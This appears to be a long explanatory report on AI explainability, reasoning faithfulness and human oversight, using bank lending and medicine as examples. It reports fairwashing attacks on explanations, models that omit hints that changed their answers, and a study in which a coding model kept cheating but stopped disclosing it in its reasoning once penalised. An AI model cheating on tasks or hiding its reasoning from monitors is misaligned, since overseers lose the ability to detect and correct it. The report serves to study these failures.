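To test stability, a validator might raise the applicant's income from £30,000 to £30,100 and recalculate the explanation. A typical score is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, over many small changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the main limitations of explanation methods. They cite earlier work that found methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, more prone to instability than gradient methods.

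A bank could make its explanations perfectly stable by sending everyone the same letter, but those explanations would be useless. If the model treats people very differently above and below an income of £30,050, a faithful explanation should also differ on either side of that threshold.

Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes "fairwashing", in which an explanation indicates that a protected attribute such as race was unimportant even though it determined the decision. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks. They can work because many explanation methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial applicants, which the model may treat differently from real ones. Deletion tests have the same weakness.

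Rawal and colleagues propose a test, AXE, that uses only real cases. It measures how well the inputs an explanation ranks highest predict the model's decisions. In their experiments, it detected a fairwashing attack that they describe as state of the art. But an input can predict a decision without causing it. If a model refuses people because of their postcode, and people in that postcode have low incomes, an explanation that cites income could score well.

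### Hints and written reasoning

A common test for language models that write out their reasoning is to add a hint to a question. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint almost certainly caused the switch in most of these cases, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

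In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge a hint that has changed their answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of cases in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases overall, from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

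DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests the score was higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one automated judge found an acknowledgment in 54% of cases and another classifier found one in 97%. Because such percentages depend so much on the judge, they are poor estimates of how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

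Young also used a rougher keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answer. The hint appeared in about 87% of reasoning texts but only 29% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A credit officer who sees only the answer would miss most of what the reasoning discloses.

Agents get much of their information from emails, documents and other tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer open-weight models on questions with two defensible sides, and let each model see which side the user preferred. This preference appeared either in the user's message or through a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as browser history. The study then checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

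All 15 models mentioned the user's preference in their reasoning less often when it came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. However, answers matched the user's preference only about half the time, so some matches may have been coincidences, which the reasoning had no reason to mention. Even so, a bank whose agent reads customers' emails shouldn't assume that results from hints in the prompt will hold for hints in those emails.

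*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step but still reach the right answer, without writing down the correction.

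### How much attribution graphs cover

Attribution graphs come with scores for how much of the model's computation they capture. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines two. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that flows through the graph's features. Completeness is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the answer.

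*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a path. If features supply 95% of the influence at each of four steps, only about 81% passes through features at all four. The rest passes through error terms, which nobody can interpret.

A graph can score well and still leave the attention patterns unexplained. A high score also doesn't mean that people have labelled the features correctly. Checking the labels requires experiments like the one that swapped Texas for California.

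### Predicting what the model will do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps to predict the model's behaviour when someone edits the prompt. This avoids the need for a known correct explanation to compare it with. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI agent investigating the error identified the names "max" and "min" as a possible cause. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

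Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity, including the sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into features somewhat like those in attribution graphs. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

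The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, so success on a planted rule may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Hint tests may have a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

The negative result doesn't cover tools that intervene in the model. Karvonen and colleagues barred them because they could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. A bank that can query its model is often better off running the experiment, which means changing one line of the loan file, running the model 30 times, and counting the refusals.

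## Whether explainable models are less accurate

A bank could avoid many of these tests by using a model that people can read directly, such as a scorecard. The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes. In its 2016 call, DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, saying that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, while decision trees are easier to explain but less accurate. DARPA cited no evidence for this in that passage. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say much the same about advanced AI models in finance, and their proposed waiver for complex models makes sense only if the tension is real.

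A fair test would train explainable and black-box models on the same data, tune them with equal effort, and compare their errors on new cases. It would use many datasets, since almost any method is the most accurate on some dataset. It would also check whether people can understand the models assumed to be explainable. Most comparisons skip this check and infer explainability from the type of model. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* is an exception that measured explainability in a user study, with five algorithms and four datasets.

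### Comparisons on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off". This fairly weak claim rules out the view that only black boxes can be accurate, but interpretable models could still be somewhat less accurate on average.

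*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no significant average difference in performance between the two kinds of model. But the neural networks in the review were mostly simple, older types. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, have usually performed better than neural networks on tabular data.

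Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard that includes these stronger opponents. They chose 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the standings from October 2026, with 99 entries. The table shows the average gap between each method's error and that of the best method on the same dataset:

| Method | June 2025 | October 2026 |
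|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| LightGBM, a boosted-tree model | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained model | not yet released | 7.6% |

These gaps are relative, so 20.6% doesn't mean the EBM gets an extra fifth of cases wrong. The EBM's gap grew mainly because the best methods improved. It trails boosted trees by much less than it trails the new pretrained models.

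The leaderboard also has chess-style ratings, which imply how often one method should beat another. LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 97%. A bank that chooses an EBM over boosted trees therefore has a reasonable chance of losing no accuracy, but it will almost always lose some compared with the best pretrained models.

A pretrained tabular model learns from a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic, before it sees the bank's data. The bank then gives it past loans and a new application together, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still understand very little about how such models compute their predictions.

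Attaching an explanation to one of these models may not reduce its accuracy, though. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) built Shapley values into a small pretrained model, which had an AUC of 0.848, the same as the plain version. For loans, the AUC is the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). So the loss of accuracy seems to come much more from requiring a readable model than from requiring an explanation. However, the impossibility theorems show that Shapley values leave much of a model's behavior undetermined.

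### How readable the readable models are

The EBM's place in the table may overstate how accurate readable models are. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that an EBM's curves and heat maps are often so irregular that people can't interpret them or check them against what they know. The leaderboard entry is also a blend of several EBMs, which is harder to read than a single EBM. Without blending, the gap is 21.2%.

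Simplifying a model can reduce its accuracy slightly or substantially, depending on the dataset. On a bike rental dataset, Koike found that an EBM restricted to one curve per input had a typical error of 99.8, against 49.4 when it could also use pairs of inputs. The pairs presumably help because the hour of the day affects rentals differently on working days and at weekends. Koike's own model, which uses 15 simple hill-shaped components, had an error of 66.0. On a diabetes dataset, all three models had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.84, so using pairs made little difference.

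The curves of an additive model can also be hard to interpret. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, points out that different sets of curves can sometimes fit the data equally well. If income and debt always rise together, for example, the data aren't enough to tell which of them matters. John urges restraint in calling such models suitable for safety-critical uses.

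A bank that wants a readable model should probably try several. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which method would do best on it.

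### Comparisons on loans

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 datasets about loan default. They included logistic regression, the usual basis for scorecards, but no additive models with curves:

| Method | Average AUC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 66.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 71.3% |
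| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 0.764 | 72.7% |

The gap between logistic regression and boosted trees is similar to the one researchers found a decade ago. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which combinations of models scored 3 to 5 AUC points higher than older methods.

We can only guess how much of the gap an EBM would close. On the general leaderboard, EBMs score about four-fifths of the way from linear models to LightGBM. If the same held for loans, an EBM's AUC would be about 0.74, two to three points behind TabPFN-3. Another option is a hybrid scorecard, which keeps the logistic regression and adds a few effects taken from decision trees. A credit officer could still read these effects if there aren't too many.

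The accuracy column can mislead because Baesens and colleagues set each model's cut-off to balance finding defaulters against false alarms, not to get as many cases right as possible. In one of the datasets, only 16% of borrowers defaulted, so a rule that approved everyone would be right 84% of the time but useless for finding defaulters.

Logistic regression, the readable model, does better in some respects. Its predictions of the average default rate were nearly unbiased, while TabPFN-3 underestimated that rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The underestimate matters little for ranking applicants, but a bank that used TabPFN-3's raw predictions to set aside money for losses would set aside too little. When Baesens and colleagues artificially reduced defaults to one in 400 loans, logistic regression scored 0.689, slightly ahead of CatBoost at 0.683 but behind TabPFN-3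 at 0.718.

### Images, text and agents

Scorecards and additive models work on tables because each column already means something. In a chest X-ray, each input is the brightness of one pixel, which gives no information about the patient until the model combines it with thousands of others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs at once. Images are an extreme case, and so is text, where "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. Even Rudin accepts that neural networks do better on images and text.

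Agents that read emails and use software have no readable alternative, so the practical question is how much performance is lost by keeping the model's written reasoning legible. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025, it added a reward for reasoning in a single language because the model had been mixing several. The reward made the reasoning easier to read, but DeepSeek reported that it slightly reduced performance.

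Developers may also have to forgo some training to keep a model's reasoning informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised an OpenAI model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They suggest that developers accept a "monitorability tax" by not training on the reasoning, even when such training would improve the model's behaviour in the short run.

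Another option is a smaller model that reasons for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor, but that it uses more computing in total. A bank might accept this for a mortgage agent, since a few extra seconds hardly matter to an applicant who expects to wait days. The option would be less attractive for an agent that has to stop a fraudulent payment before it goes through.

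### Two opposed conclusions

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that people should use interpretable models instead of black boxes. If a post hoc explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. Since it doesn't, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, the difference in accuracy is often small, and people who can read a model can find mistakes in it and improve it. When many models are equally good, there is also some reason to expect that one of them is simple.

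Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. In 2019, this rule might have covered a good share of decisions based on tabular data. Taken literally, it would cover few of them now, because the best pretrained models beat the interpretable EBM nearly everywhere on the October 2026 leaderboard.

The leaderboard doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't test part of Rudin's argument. Erickson and colleagues tested models without anyone designing better inputs, and they acknowledge that doing so could change the ranking. A credit expert who reads a scorecard and notices that it treats students oddly might close some of the accuracy gap by adding a better input. Rudin's milder proposal, to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, also holds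 up well. It would cost a bank little and give it a figure for its own loans in place of a general argument.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that insisting on an interpretable model in medicine could harm patients if the model is less accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medical theories about why a treatment works are often incomplete or wrong. London therefore thinks it is more important to test carefully whether a treatment works than to explain why.

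*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) adds that current explanations can't reassure a doctor about a model's output for an individual patient. A heat map may show that a network relied on the right part of an X-ray, but not whether it found anything medically relevant there. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, including on data from other places. Rudin would agree about heat maps. The disagreement is over whether testing can replace a model that people can read.

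The loan results give London some support. Baesens and colleagues discovered TabPFN-3's bias by comparing predicted and actual defaults, without understanding how the model works, and a bank could correct the bias with standard statistical methods.

Testing only finds errors that show up in the test data. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe models trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A black box could learn the same pattern, pass every test on those records, and then recommend sending asthmatic patients home. Anyone who read the model could see the mistake before it was used, whereas a clinical trial might reveal it only after patients had been harmed.

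Lenders have a similar gap in their data, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Validation is also harder to keep up to date with pretrained models. *TabAbax* warns that mislabelled or outdated examples among the past cases can silently degrade such a model's predictions. A supplier may also change the model itself after it has been tested, which makes London's comparison with aspirin less apt.

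### What a point of accuracy is worth

Suppose a bank makes 100,000 loan decisions a year, and a readable model is one percentage point less accurate than an opaque one. The readable model would make 1,000 more errors a year, but it is still the better choice if it helps credit officers catch enough additional errors to make up the difference.

Let $e$ be the opaque model's error rate and $g$ the gap. If officers catch a share $c_o$ of the opaque model's errors and $c_r$ of the readable model's, the readable model leaves fewer errors when

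$$c_r > \frac{g + e\,c_o}{e + g}$$

If officers catch none of the opaque model's errors, the break-even points are:

| Case | Errors, opaque model | Errors, readable model | Share of the readable model's errors to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point gap, 72.7% accuracy | 27,300 | 28,300 | 3.5% |
| One-point gap, 98% accuracy | 2,000 | 3,000 | 33% |
| TabPFN-3 against logistic regression | 27,300 | 33,300 | 18% |

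A one-point gap in accuracy is easier to make up when both models are often wrong than when both are nearly always right. Loan default is hard to predict, so the case for a readable model is stronger there than in a task where the opaque model makes few mistakes.

The 3.5% is too low, though. Officers may already catch some of the opaque model's errors, for example when an applicant complains. If they catch 10% of them, they have to catch 13.2% of the readable model's errors to break even. They will also overturn some correct decisions. If they catch none of the opaque model's errors but wrongly reverse 1% of the readable model's 71,700 correct decisions, they add 717 errors, and the break-even share rises from 3.5% to 6.1%.

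Many errors are also impossible to catch, such as those caused by a later job loss. If half of the 28,300 errors are like this, the officers have to find 1,000 of the other 14,150, or 7%. Experiments are needed to test whether people can do even that.

Some errors also cost more than others. A bank may lose far more on a default than it would have earned from a good borrower it refused, so catching 1,000 defaults could be worth more to the bank than avoiding 1,000 mistaken refusals. Applicants would probably weigh the two errors differently.

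However, a validator can correct many errors at once, before officers review any files. Suppose an odd dip in an additive model's income curve causes 1,000 wrongful refusals a year. Correcting the dip would close the whole one-point gap.

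## Experiments on people deciding with explanations

A readable model makes up for lower accuracy only if people use it to catch more mistakes. An explanation attached to a black box must also help people catch mistakes, so a credit officer who sees the reasons for a refusal should get better at judging whether it was right. In most experiments, explanations have done little to make people's decisions more accurate, and in several they made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was right.

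### How the experiments work

The standard experiment compares people deciding alone, with the AI's advice, and with both the advice and an explanation. The difference between the first two conditions shows the effect of the advice, and the difference between the last two shows what the explanation adds. A study without the advice-only condition can't separate the two effects.

People can also go wrong in two ways. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call it overreliance when someone accepts wrong advice and underreliance when someone rejects right advice. Suppose a mortgage model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and credit officers either accept or reverse each recommendation:

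| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice reversed | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 78 |

The explanation raises accuracy by four points, but the officers accept 14 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. They would have scored 80 by accepting all of its advice. The explanation would look successful in an experiment that reported only overall accuracy. It would look even better in one that gave only correct advice, as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did to keep a pilot study short.

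Deferring to the AI helps most when the AI is much better than the person. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and in all of them the AI would have done better alone. In spotting fake reviews, for example, people scored 51%, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Some later experiments therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that they would gain little by trusting it blindly.

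### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website for the programme's tools. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from 2021, that the programme's user studies had 12,700 participants. About 10,800 of them took part without supervision, for example online.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse. Turek gives no effect sizes, so these findings serve better as hypotheses than as estimates.

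Understanding a model can differ from doing the job well. In one experiment, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the programme's clearer successes. Participants defended a base in the video game StarCraft II and could hand half of their soldiers to an AI. The researchers had trained the AI to fail in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After studying explanations of recorded games, participants were better at predicting when the AI would fail and scored higher. Some moved their own soldiers to lure enemies away from the places that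 triggered a failure.

This took a lot of teaching. An experimenter led each participant through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Some participants still rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail in that way. Participants also learned about the AI from explanations between games, whereas a credit officer who gets an explanation with each file has to read it while making the decision.

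### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments on readable models with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight inputs. The predictions were almost identical in every condition.

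People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though following the model would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments.

More surprisingly, when the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw its formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who saw a black box. The formula they saw added $350,000 per bathroom, which valued the bathrooms alone at more than $1 million. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

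The formula probably distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing them the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms also removed the effect.

This weakens the case for expecting credit officers to catch a scorecard's errors as they work through files, but not the case for having validators read the scorecard beforehand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the awkward apartments by reading their formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Their participants also earned a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so they had no financial reason to look closely.

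### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* paid participants for accuracy. They judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%. Those who also saw LIME highlights, which marked the words that most influenced the AI, got 88%. On all three tasks, adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

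The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes themselves.

The experiment also tested a more balanced explanation, which gave reasons for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, since a person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. On the reviews, explanations from a human expert did no better than the software's. A bank with a well-calibrated model might therefore start by showing officers the model's confidence, which is cheaper than explaining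 every recommendation.

Explanations from language models can have the same effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), these explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable.

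### Experiments with clinicians

Bad advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

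Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect against this. They randomised 457 US hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard model and from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed:

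| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the bias by showing that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet clinicians who saw the explanations did only about two points better than those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

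*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans under all three standard conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was statistically significant.

The most favourable recent result comes from explanations in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to each of 101 US radiologists. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three formats:

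| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain, and it also did 7.2 points better than the short answer.

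Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. That is plausible in comparison with the list of five, which seems to have kept doctors from thinking of anything else. But radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or the short answer, so the conclusion is doubtful for that comparison. Part of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. That would raise the accuracy of a doctor who follows the advice by five percentage points.

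Their attempts to separate the two effects gave different results. The reasoning format still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right. It had no significant advantage on the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this analysis leaves out the cases where the AI's help could have made the most difference. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists, so the doctors would have gained by deferring to it more.

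### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people rely too much on AI when checking its advice isn't worth the effort. In a simple version of their argument, a person checks if

$$q\,d\,L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal this, $L$ is the cost of letting the mistake through, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check reveals half of the mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs the credit officer 40 minutes of complaints and paperwork. A check then saves one minute on average, so an officer who wants to save time will check only if it takes less than a minute.

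An explanation can help by making a decision easier to check or the check more likely to succeed. Shapley values do little to help with either, because an officer can know that debt accounted for 70% of a refusal without knowing whether the refusal was right. If an agent took "annual income: £2,500" from a payslip, a link to that payslip would let the officer find the mistake in seconds.

To test the theory, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones (50 squares by 50), because following a coloured line is much easier than solving a maze of that size.

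In other experiments in the series, explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more than harder ones, such as a route written out as "left, up, right, up". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

This explains why explanations helped so little on the law school questions. Those questions were hard, but checking a written argument for an answer takes about as much thought as working out the answer. The maze is also an unusually favourable case, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the suggestion is right. Very few explanations of a loan refusal or a diagnosis prove that the decision is right. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that the biased model was using the wrong features, but this barely helped them. People may also need to know how to recognise a warning sign and what to do about it.

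Two studies from November 2026 fit this account fairly well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to say they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on it less. These are correlations, and people who already distrust an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence. Some participants took logical fallacies in the explanations as a sign that the AI was unreliable.

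*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in words slightly increased the share of cases in which people accepted correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The study detected no drop in how often people overrode wrong advice.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder for people to accept advice without thinking, for example by delaying it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, so a bank couldn't count on it to help every officer.

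Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing people to think also reduced their reliance on correct advice, and that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that chose its interface by asking officers which one they preferred could therefore pick one that leads to worse decisions.

A related idea is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the model's advice, and the apartment experiments suggest that this helps them notice unusual cases. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and had little effect afterwards. Delaying the advice may therefore protect people from a bad model but also deprive them of much of the benefit of a good one. Whether to delay it should depend on how often the model is wrong and whether people could catch its mistakes.

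### Reviews of the evidence and the limits of the laboratory

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone does. The meta-analysis predates the experiments with language-model explanations, so it doesn't show whether reasoning in words works better.

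Study quality is another problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among people who weren't medical experts, and another was a survey of clinicians' opinions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that researchers often don't test explainable AI on people at all.

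Laboratory tasks also differ from high-stakes work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Most participants in the online experiments were new to the task and used the AI for less than an hour, whereas a credit officer may work with the same model for years and learn where it makes mistakes. The clinicians in these experiments diagnosed patients from written cases and images, and their errors harmed nobody.

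Participants also see far more bad advice than most people would at work. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms and 6 of 30 mazes, and half of the predictions shown to the clinicians in Jabbour's study came from the biased model. If a bank's model is wrong in 2% of cases instead of 30%, each check is one-fifteenth as likely to find an error, and officers will probably check less. Higher stakes are a reason to check more, since a wrongful refusal can mean a family loses a house. But that loss falls on the applicant, and an officer who bears none of it may have little reason to spend longer on the file.

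## Experiments on operators supervising autonomous systems

Someone supervising a driverless vehicle has to notice trouble and take control before the vehicle hits something, often after hours in which nothing went wrong. A credit officer who has doubts about a refusal can review it later.

### What the supervisor needs to see

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), proposed three levels of information that an autonomous system should give its operator. It adapted the levels from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which says that people have to perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next.

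Researchers have tried the model on a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Its display might show the following:

| Level | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the mule is doing | Heading for the meeting point by the eastern path, battery at 60% |
| 2 | Why | Saving time currently has priority over saving battery |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | Arrival in 12 minutes with 35% battery, but an obstacle may block the path |

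*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which people watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring a robotic mule. Each person used four versions of the mule's display. When the display also gave the mule's predictions, people understood its reasons better, anticipated its actions better, and trusted it most. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was about the same with all four versions. Participants never had to intervene, so the experiment didn't test whether better understanding leads to better interventions.

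According to a report by DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, Chen and colleagues thought that an operator short of time might not need all three levels, only the proposed action and its expected result. If the mule is about to walk into a busy road, for example, the operator can learn the reasons later.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

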